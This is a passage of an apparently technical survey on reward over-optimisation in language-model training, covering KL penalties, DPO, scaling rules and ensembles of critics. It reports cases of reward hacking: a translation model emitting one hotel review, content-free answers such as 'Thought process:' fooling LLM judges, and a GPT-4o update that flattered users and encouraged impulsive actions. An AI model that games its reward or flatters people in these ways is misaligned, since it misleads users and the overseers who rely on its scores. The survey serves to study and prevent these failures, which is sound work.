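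Stopping at a moderate divergence is still useful, and a penalty is a convenient way to do it. The penalty may also matter more when the critic scores only one quality. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep the text coherent when they trained with style critics. Gao and colleagues' critics scored the overall quality of answers, so their experiment can't show that a style critic would do equally well without the penalty.

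### The same pattern without a separate critic

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a generator on people's choices without first training a critic. It rearranges the formula for the optimal generator to express the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(y) = β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β × log Z,

where β is again the KL coefficient. For two answers to the same prompt, Z is the same and cancels out of the difference in reward. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the generator to predict people's choices. For example, suppose training has made the preferred answer e² times as probable as under the reference model, and has divided the other answer's probability by e³. With β = 0.1, the difference in reward is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the predicted chance of the right choice is 62%.

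Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is still prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate critic to exploit. They trained generators with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the generator's summary to the one in the dataset.

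As the KL divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after 25% of the training data and then got worse. The smallest generator moved furthest from its reference model and over-optimised almost immediately. The largest was less prone to over-optimisation, and its win rate fell little or not at all with IPO. Correcting for answer length changed the curve, but the win rate still fell.

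Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic function of KL divergence. But a quadratic function of d fitted about equally well, and their best-of-n formula is also quadratic in d. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but don't show which formula is right.

The explanation for DPO must differ from the one for a separate critic, because DPO never scores new text during training. Its training data, however, leaves the probabilities of most texts undetermined. In an example adapted from the paper, a prompt has three possible answers. In the dataset, the first answer is chosen over the second once, and the second over the first once. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained generator also gives them equal probability. Probabilities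 of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore minimise the loss, but so do 5%, 5% and 90%, even though nobody judged the third answer. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that over-optimisation persists across RLHF, DPO and selection among samples. Training without a separate reward model, as in DPO, therefore still requires knowing when to stop.

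### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule in which the achievable improvement grows with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed.

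Their theory treats the quality of each possible text as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each text has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. The average improvement then can't exceed

σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The first limit applies because a generator that stays close to its reference model can't concentrate enough on the best texts. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M texts and give no information about any others. Even someone who knew the exact quality of every text in the data could only pick the best suitable one. If quality is normally distributed, the expected quality of that text grows very slowly with the number of texts to choose from.

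With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 5.3, so the improvement can't exceed 3.3. Ten times as many comparisons raise the logarithm to 7.6 and the limit to 3.9. The extra data justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimisation but raises the limit by only a fifth. Doubling the original limit would take about 80 billion comparisons.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows p for a real task. The paper also proves that a suitable critic can achieve an improvement of similar size, but with √(2M) in place of 2M inside the logarithm. The theory thus gives how fast the KL budget should grow with the data, but not an exact budget.

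Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and critics of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the critics on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding new prompts as the dataset grew. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The table shows how much of the variation in this peak each formula explained for the smallest critic.

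| Formula for the improvement | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The noisy labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, and about a third of them differed from the exact labels. Both logarithmic formulas fitted far better than the other two, which is good evidence for strongly diminishing returns. The evidence for the square root is weaker. The formula with the square root fitted slightly better than the plain logarithm for the two larger critics, but the plain logarithm did slightly better for the smallest critic with noisy labels, and each fit used only ten dataset sizes.

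The theory explains why improvement stops, but not why quality falls. Its ideal critic gives each text a score equal to the text's expected quality, given the data. When the generator maximises that score, the average gold score equals the average critic score, so allowing more KL divergence can't reduce quality. If quality does fall, the critic must be using its data less well than the ideal critic would.

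The experiments selected or reweighted samples from an unchanged generator, so they do not show whether the rule holds when training changes the generator. They also used no human preferences. Only eight of the 128 test prompts were for creative writing.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Ordinary noise in a critic's scores can't explain the fall either. Suppose the critic's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 0.25. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a text is then a fixed fraction of its score, here 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80%. A text that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6, and one that scores 4 has 3.2. More optimisation therefore always raises expected quality, though by less than it raises the score.

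The result can be very different if extreme errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed rewards, a generator can raise its average reward by any amount while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

A generator can raise its average reward by very rarely producing texts with enormous scores. If it raises the share of texts that score above t to 1/t, the average reward rises by at least about 1, because these texts contribute more than t × 1/t = 1 to the average. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the original probability of a score above t was t⁻³, which is heavy-tailed, or exp(−t), which is not.

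| t | New share of texts above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

The KL divergence falls almost to zero with the heavy tail, because texts with very high scores were never extremely rare, but stays at about 1 nat with the exponential tail.

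If the enormous scores are errors and true quality is not heavy-tailed, such a generator is hardly better than the original, since nearly all its texts are unchanged. The KL penalty can't prevent this, because the generator's KL divergence from the original is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They don't claim that training must lead to it, because other generators can also reach very high rewards.

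They then looked for heavy tails in two existing preference models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random and generated texts, and searched for token sequences with high scores. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, though one was ambiguous. The search found no sequence that would let a generator gain much reward with little KL divergence from its original distribution. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but not proof, because a search can't cover every possible text.

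Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit if a critic's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality is also light-tailed and has no upper bound. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, probably because a critic's errors depend on the quality of the text.

An example from their paper shows how this can happen. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The critic scores texts exactly unless their quality is within 1 of the average, in which case it adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. The table, calculated for this example, shows the average quality of the texts that score above each cut-off.

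| Critic's score above | Share of texts | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.32 |

Mild selection works well because it removes bad texts. Strict selection mostly keeps mediocre texts with large errors, because they outnumber the excellent texts with equally high scores. At still higher cut-offs, average quality slowly rises towards 1 and then stops improving. (The paper gives this limit as 0.)

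A similarity score such as CARP's can't be heavy-tailed, because a cosine never exceeds 1. The log-likelihood reward of CARP CoOp also has an upper bound. These bounds rule out catastrophic Goodhart in its strict form but don't prevent quality from falling. If CARP gives its highest scores for sadness to clumsy stories about funerals, a generator trained to maximise those scores can get worse by learning to write such stories.

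### What these measurements leave out

The gold score in all these experiments comes from a model, so it can differ from human judgement. For the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, which is the usual answer. By the gold score, selecting from 30,000 answers worked better than selecting from 10, but most people would disagree.

In the online discussion, leogao distinguished three sources of error:

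- The critic is less reliable on texts unlike its training data.
- It doesn't fit its training data perfectly.
- The data doesn't perfectly reflect what people want.

The synthetic experiments measure the first two but not the third. Gao and colleagues also warn that their small critics and gold model may share errors, in which case the gold score would understate the damage. This is quite possible, since both are GPT-3 models.

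Even a stronger judge can miss over-optimisation. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a preference model that favoured long answers, a curve based on GPT-4's ratings would have shown an improvement where people saw a clear decline.

The same formulas may also not apply to similarity critics, since Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used preference models, and Rafailov and colleagues used no separate critic. There appears to be no comparable curve of gold score against KL divergence for CARP or any other similarity critic. The closest evidence comes from image captioning, where *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (2024) reports that captions became degraded and repetitive as reinforcement learning continued to raise their CLIP score. In image generation, *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that proxy scores rose rapidly during training while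 gold scores fell sharply. Both results suggest that over-optimisation is not limited to preference models of text, but neither paper gives a value of α or β usable for a story critic.

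## What text looks like when the critic is gamed

A falling gold score shows that quality is getting worse, but not what is going wrong in the text. In reward gaming, also called reward hacking, a generator scores well by exploiting the critic's errors instead of doing what people wanted. The result can range from an overused word, like "punched" in the CARP samples, to an answer with no content.

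### Favoured words

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the investigators to check those words too. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

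With GPT-5.4 the creatures became even more common, especially among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. This setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the number of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with the setting as without it.

The instructions explained part of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how it computed this reward or how large the score differences were. Each comparison was within the same task, so the topic can't explain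 the result. But the outputs with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, so the audit doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the score.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes the spread partly to a feedback loop. The reward makes outputs with the word more common, some of these outputs are used as examples in later training by imitation, and the next model uses the word even more readily. Many of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

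The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature that isn't clearly relevant.

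As in the earlier example of stories that mention a homeless person, a KL penalty does little to prevent such a habit. Raising goblin mentions from one response in 1,000 to one in 20, with nothing else changed, adds only about 0.15 nats of KL divergence per response, a penalty of 0.015 at β = 0.1. The habit is also hard to notice, because one goblin in a single answer does no harm.

### Text that suits any reference

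A critic that compares an output with a reference should give a low score to an unrelated output. BLEURT, a machine translation metric, uses a trained language model to compare a translation with a reference and predict the translation's quality. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that training can produce sentences to which BLEURT does not give a low score, even when they are unrelated to the reference.

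They trained translation models in the ordinary way, then continued training with one of several metrics as the objective in each run. For each source sentence, the model generated 12 candidate translations, and training shifted probability towards those with high scores. The basic objective had no KL penalty. The experiments covered translation between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions.

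Training an English-to-German translation model on BLEURT, a learned metric, raised its BLEURT score by 15%. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, fell by 100%, and scores on two other learned metrics went from positive to negative. The model had begun to produce the same German hotel review for every source sentence. The review twice praises the hotel's location and helpful staff, and twice uses "hilfehilfsbereit", which is not a German word. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a wish for everlasting sunshine.

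The most common version of the review appeared 689 times among the translations of 3,003 test sentences. Another version, which differed only in one capital letter, appeared 386 times. Together they made up 36% of the output.

Yan and colleagues trace the problem partly to the data. The translation corpus contained many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce similar text. They suggest that BLEURT did not penalise such sentences because it was trained on the same kind of corpus. If so, the generator was most fluent in the kind of text that BLEURT misjudged. The error also depended on the language. In translation into English, training on BLEURT improved several other metrics too, so testing only in that direction would have made BLEURT look safe.

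Another metric, BARTScore, scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it, and such metrics tend to favour text that is easy to generate. When the team trained a German-to-English translation model on it, the most frequent output was "Mallorca!" over and over. The team also found endings that can be added to a correct translation without lowering its score on a variant of BARTScore.

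Training on COMET, a third learned metric, caused no such collapse. Scores on a related metric, UniTE, also rose, while BLEU fell by 15%. This may mean the translations kept the meaning of the reference but used different words. However, COMET and UniTE build on the same pretrained model, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics with a common base tend to agree. The rise in both scores is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

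### Length, format and a confident tone

Newer preference models can be biased against long answers, although preference models have a reputation for rewarding them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then pad the correct answer to about 477 words. A preference model without a length bias should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is short or padded.

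| Preference model | Chose the short correct answer | Chose the padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one of similar length, and its 83.7% comes from a preference for long text. The four newer models performed much better on short answers, but padding made them choose the wrong answer more often. Fein and colleagues explain that the developers selected training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Padding can make an answer worse, so some penalty is reasonable, but it shouldn't be large enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one. A generator trained on DeBERTa would learn to ramble, whereas one trained on the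 AllenAI model might learn to leave out steps.

Length bias is not always this large. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset for training assistants, examined 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The responses the preference model chose were only 7.5% longer than those it rejected, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor. Even so, the model chose the longest response for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if its choices were unrelated to length.

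Steering selects among responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation between score and length is the one among those responses. In general instruction-following, Fein and colleagues found that its absolute value averaged only 0.10 across their five critics. If scores and lengths follow a normal distribution, best-of-64 with a correlation of 0.10 returns texts about 0.23 standard deviations longer or shorter than average, depending on the direction of the bias. A correlation of 0.31 would shift length by about 0.73 standard deviations.

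A generator can inflate other surface features just as easily without improving its answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several by simple counts: line breaks, exclamation marks, the asterisks that produce bold type, and the share of a response's words that also occur in the user's question.

A confident tone is harder to measure but may do more damage. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, their critics ranked those answers above incorrect ones 22.6 percentage points less often on average. All five critics also generally ranked a wrong answer higher without such a phrase than with one.

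Correcting one of these biases can make a generator exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter model with a Skywork critic and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. With the strongest penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty showed neither change.

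Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedging lengthens an answer and lowers the critic's score, so the length penalty and the critic both train the model to stop hedging. The cause of the fall in accuracy is less clear. Shorter answers may have left out some of the working that helped the model find the right answer. In that case, the penalty would have reduced accuracy directly, and the fall would not be a sign that the model was exploiting the critic's preference for confidence.

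### Long lists

The emotion-naming model AffectGPT-R1 learned to pad its answers with extra emotion words. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in a closely related model. That model's reward compares its words with human labels using emotion wheels, which group words with similar meanings, so "joyful" counts as correct when the label is "happy".

Suppose the label for a clip is "worried". "Anxious" is a good answer. "Anxious, nervous, uneasy, sad, irritated" is safer, because the synonyms "nervous" and "uneasy" don't lower the score, and "sad" and "irritated" would help if the label had been different. It is also a worse description, because the reader can no longer tell which emotion the person is showing.

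The team multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words than there were labels, and compared three versions of the penalty. With p words in the answer and y labels, the strictest was 1/(p − y + 1), the middle one y/p and the loosest log y / log p. For nine words and three labels, these give 0.14, 0.33 and 0.50. If there is only one label, however, the log formula becomes the strictest, giving zero for any answer of two or more words because log 1 is 0.

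All three penalties stopped the overlong answers. The score was 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. A comparable model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84. The long lists can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement, even though they were the most visible change in the output. Training may make a generator's text much worse to read for a very small gain in reward.

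### Agreement and flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy". OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

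The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

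Adding a useful reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.5 and 0.8. If votes have a weight of 20% and the main reward has the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.64. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer scores higher once votes have a weight above 40%, although both rewards score the answers as before. The company hasn't published the real weights.

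The usual tests didn't reveal the problem. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as the new reward, so it could show that users approved of the answers in the moment without showing that the answers were good for them.

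Critics can also favour agreement with the user when no user is voting. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a preference model could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five critics then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Some deference is useful, since users are often right. The team found no simple correction that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without causing other problems.

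### Answers with no content

A language-model judge can accept a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and the generator's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The generator was writing only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

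The team then tested a range of judges on ten such responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in several languages. The table shows how often some of the judges wrongly accepted them on a set of factual and common-sense questions.

| Judge | "Thought process:" | A colon | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 77.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
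| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 15.7% | 9.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

These figures make the collapse easy to understand. A generator that solved half of the questions would get an average reward of 0.50 if the judge assessed its real attempts perfectly. If it wrote "Thought process:" every time instead, it would get 0.67 from Qwen2.5-72B. Unless the generator can solve more than two thirds of the questions, it gets more reward by writing that phrase than by attempting them.

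The larger Qwen model was fooled much more often than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the question from the judge's instructions made these errors much rarer, while step-by-step reasoning and majority voting didn't reliably help. One possible explanation is that a capable judge works out the answer itself and matches that answer, instead of the response, to the reference.

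The team retrained two judges with 20,000 additional examples of wrong responses, each containing only the first sentence of a solution. Both were then fooled far less often, but the larger one still accepted a lone comma as a correct answer 5.1% of the time on a set of harder reasoning questions.

The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them were already hard to fool in this way. The judges also had a reference answer to compare with, which a judge that rates stories against a rubric usually lacks, so its error rates could be quite different. Blank and one-word inputs are so easy to test that there is little excuse for skipping them before training.

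### Loss of variety

A critic that scores each text separately gives the hundredth copy of a story the same score as the first. Repetition therefore lowers the generator's reward only through the KL penalty, and even a collapse from 1,000 equally likely plots to one raises the KL divergence by only 6.9 nats.

Best-of-n limits this sort of collapse. With best-of-64, a plot that originally appears in one story in 1,000 can appear in at most 6.4% of stories, 64 times its original rate.

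One measure of variety is the probability that two outputs drawn at random are the same. In the BLEURT experiment, two versions of a hotel review made up 36% of the translations, so the chance of drawing a hotel review both times was 0.36², or about 13%. That chance should have been close to zero, because the source sentences differed.

Stories need a looser test, since two of them can have the same plot without sharing a sentence. One could label each story's plot, setting and ending, then calculate how often two stories for the same prompt have matching labels. The reference model needs the same test for comparison, because some prompts leave little room for variety and some generators are repetitive before any steering. Average quality ratings can't replace this test, because a generator that always tells the same good story will score very well if readers rate each story separately.

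Maximising the reward alone leads to a single text even with a flawless critic, so loss of variety doesn't prove that the critic is wrong. The hotel review was a case of gaming because it was a bad translation, regardless of how often it appeared.

### Gaming and excess

A generator can also follow a stated preference but take it too far. Suppose someone asks for sadder stories and gets one in which every character dies alone. If readers find it extremely sad, the critic has scored its sadness correctly, and the mistake was asking for as much sadness as possible. If a story instead gets a high score just by repeating the word "grief", the generator has gamed the critic. A better critic would help only with the second problem.

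Researchers can tell these apart by asking readers about the preference and about quality separately. They would collect stories at several strengths of steering, from none to very strong, and show them in pairs to readers who don't know the critic's scores. They would ask some readers to choose the sadder story in each pair, and others to choose the one they would rather read.

| What happened | Critic's score | Readers' judgement of sadness | Readers' judgement of quality |
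|---|---|---|---|
| The steering worked | Rises | Rises | Steady or rises |
| The generator overdid the preference | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| The generator gamed the critic | Rises | Steady or falls | Usually falls |

The same run can move from one row to another as the steering gets stronger. Asking about only one of the two qualities would leave the result ambiguous. For example, the labelling test that Castricato and colleagues used can detect some gaming but not excess. For the preference "evil", asking which story's main character behaves worse would be a stricter test.

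By this standard, the hotel review is clearly gaming. The GPT-4o update is less obvious, because users' votes may have measured their immediate approval quite accurately, and the mistake was to give that approval so much weight. The goblin metaphors could be gaming or a real preference taken too far. A goblin metaphor may well make an answer nerdier, in which case the Nerdy responses overdid a real preference. But nobody had asked for nerdiness in the responses without the Nerdy setting.

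The stories in such an experiment have to come from the steered generator. Lamparth and colleagues prove the related result that no score calculated on a fixed set of texts can show whether a correction to a critic removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far. In their proof, the critic, the correction and the test texts stay the same, and changing only the reference model is enough to produce each of these outcomes after training. They recommend measuring true quality on the trained model's outputs, together with features that the correction wasn't supposed to affect, such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

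One could adapt this to sad stories by tracking features that have little to do with sadness. If the steered stories are twice as long or full of exclamation marks, the critic is probably rewarding something other than sadness. A rise in funerals is harder to interpret, because sad stories contain more funerals anyway.

A more direct test is to edit the stories. An evaluator replaces the suspicious word or scene in 200 high-scoring stories with a neutral one, scores them again, and asks readers which version of each story is sadder. If the critic's score drops but readers choose the two versions about equally often, the critic was rewarding the feature even though it didn't make the stories sadder. With 200 comparisons, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 split among readers. Any edit can make a text clumsier, so the evaluator should also make an equally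 large edit to an unrelated detail in the same number of stories, to measure how much editing alone lowers the score.

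## Limiting and detecting over-optimisation

An experimenter can weaken the optimisation, make the critic's score more cautious, change the reward, retrain the critic or restrict how training changes the generator. All of these leave some exploitable errors, so a run also needs checks that don't depend on the critic that supplies the reward.

### Stopping before quality falls

The easiest countermeasure is to optimise less. In reinforcement learning, developers can save the generator at intervals and keep the version with the highest true quality, or set a KL budget (a limit on divergence from the reference model). In best-of-n, they can draw fewer samples.

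Suppose 2% of a generator's texts exploit the critic, getting the highest scores despite having a quality of 0. For every other text, quality equals the percentile of its score, from 0 to 0.98. The average quality under best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) × 0.98ⁿ⁺¹.

| n | Chance that the selected text is an exploit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.72 |
| 7 | 13% | 0.74 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.67 |
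| 64 | 73% | 0.26 |

Seven samples are best here, but 13% of the selected texts still exploit the critic's error. Drawing fewer samples makes the error affect the selection less often but does not correct it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the best n from a calibration set of texts with both a critic's score and a true score. Best-of-n makes a text whose critic's score is at percentile u (written as a fraction) about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as it is in a single random sample. Weighting the true scores by this factor gives an estimate of average quality for any n, without new samples. The weights become very uneven as n grows, which makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 random texts and n = 64, it is about as noisy as a plain average of 31 texts, so it makes sense to collect extra judgements of texts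 that the critic scores highly.

Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded measure of quality, average quality has at most one peak or trough as n grows. This is true if quality changes direction at most once as the critic's score rises, but not in general. Suppose texts have a quality of 1 if their scores fall between the 70th and 80th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.9th, and a quality of 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.17 at n = 4, 0.03 at n = 20 and 0.25 at n = 700. A real critic is unlikely to behave like this, but average quality could still rise at a larger n after it first falls.

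Soft best-of-n picks one of n generated texts at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large λ makes it nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring text. In a simulation with 60,000 responses, where the critic that scored them was wrong only about the top 5%, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n = 50 onwards. In tests with small trained critics and a larger model as the gold standard, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak quality and avoided the fall at larger n. When a critic's scores always conflicted with the gold standard, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the critic.

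Tuning n, λ or a KL budget in this way requires true scores, and noise in those scores can make a version look better than it is. Suppose ten saved versions of a generator are equally good, and readers compare 100 stories from each with stories from the reference model. Each win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the version with the highest win rate will on average seem about 8 points better than it is. Re-estimating the chosen version's win rate from a new set of comparisons removes this bias.

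### Combining several critics

If critics make different mistakes, a text that one scores too highly may get lower scores from the others. The experimenter can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract the standard deviation from the average to penalise disagreement. The table applies these rules to four invented stories, with "sad" as the stated preference.

| Story | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C | Average | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation |
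|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet story about a loss | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Repeats the word "grief" | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| Clumsy funeral scene | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Sad story in an unusual form | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Used alone, Critic A would rank the repetition of "grief" first, while all three rules for combining the critics' scores rank it third or last. But all three rules rank the clumsy funeral first, because all three critics score it too high. The two cautious rules also rank the unusual story below the quiet one, although only one critic gives the unusual story a low score.

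The critics' scores must be on a common scale before the lowest is taken. Only the differences between a Bradley–Terry critic's scores are meaningful, so one critic's scores could all be 5 points higher, and that critic would then never supply the lowest score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this by training each critic to keep the sum of its scores for the two responses in a pair close to zero.

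They also measured how similar critics are to one another. They trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each version into five critics by fine-tuning with different seeds. All 25 critics of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference data. Yet when two critics built on different versions each picked the best of 16 texts, they picked different texts more than half the time. Critics built on the same version agreed more often and gave inflated scores to the texts the others picked.

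In best-of-n selection of Reddit post summaries, those chosen by the largest single critics beat the unsteered generator's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five critics with the same base model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five with different base models raised it to 90%. These figures may be too favourable, because a larger critic trained on the same preference data judged the comparisons. Using the lowest score generally worked less well than the other ways of combining scores.

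Averaging the scores of several reward models did not prevent all reward gaming, even when they were built on different base models. After reinforcement learning against the average of five reward models, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. Each reward model had learned to favour these features, so averaging could not remove the preference.

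Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a simple formula for the effect of shared errors. If J critics have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between any two errors is ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent critics. In their tests, four critics were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of critics would be worth only 1.8.

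Measuring disagreement between critics can't detect an error they all share. The funeral scene's scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 could be right, or all three critics could be overrating a story that deserves 0.2. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining five critics to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. None clearly beat the plain average, which chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single critic. The generator solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed small differences.

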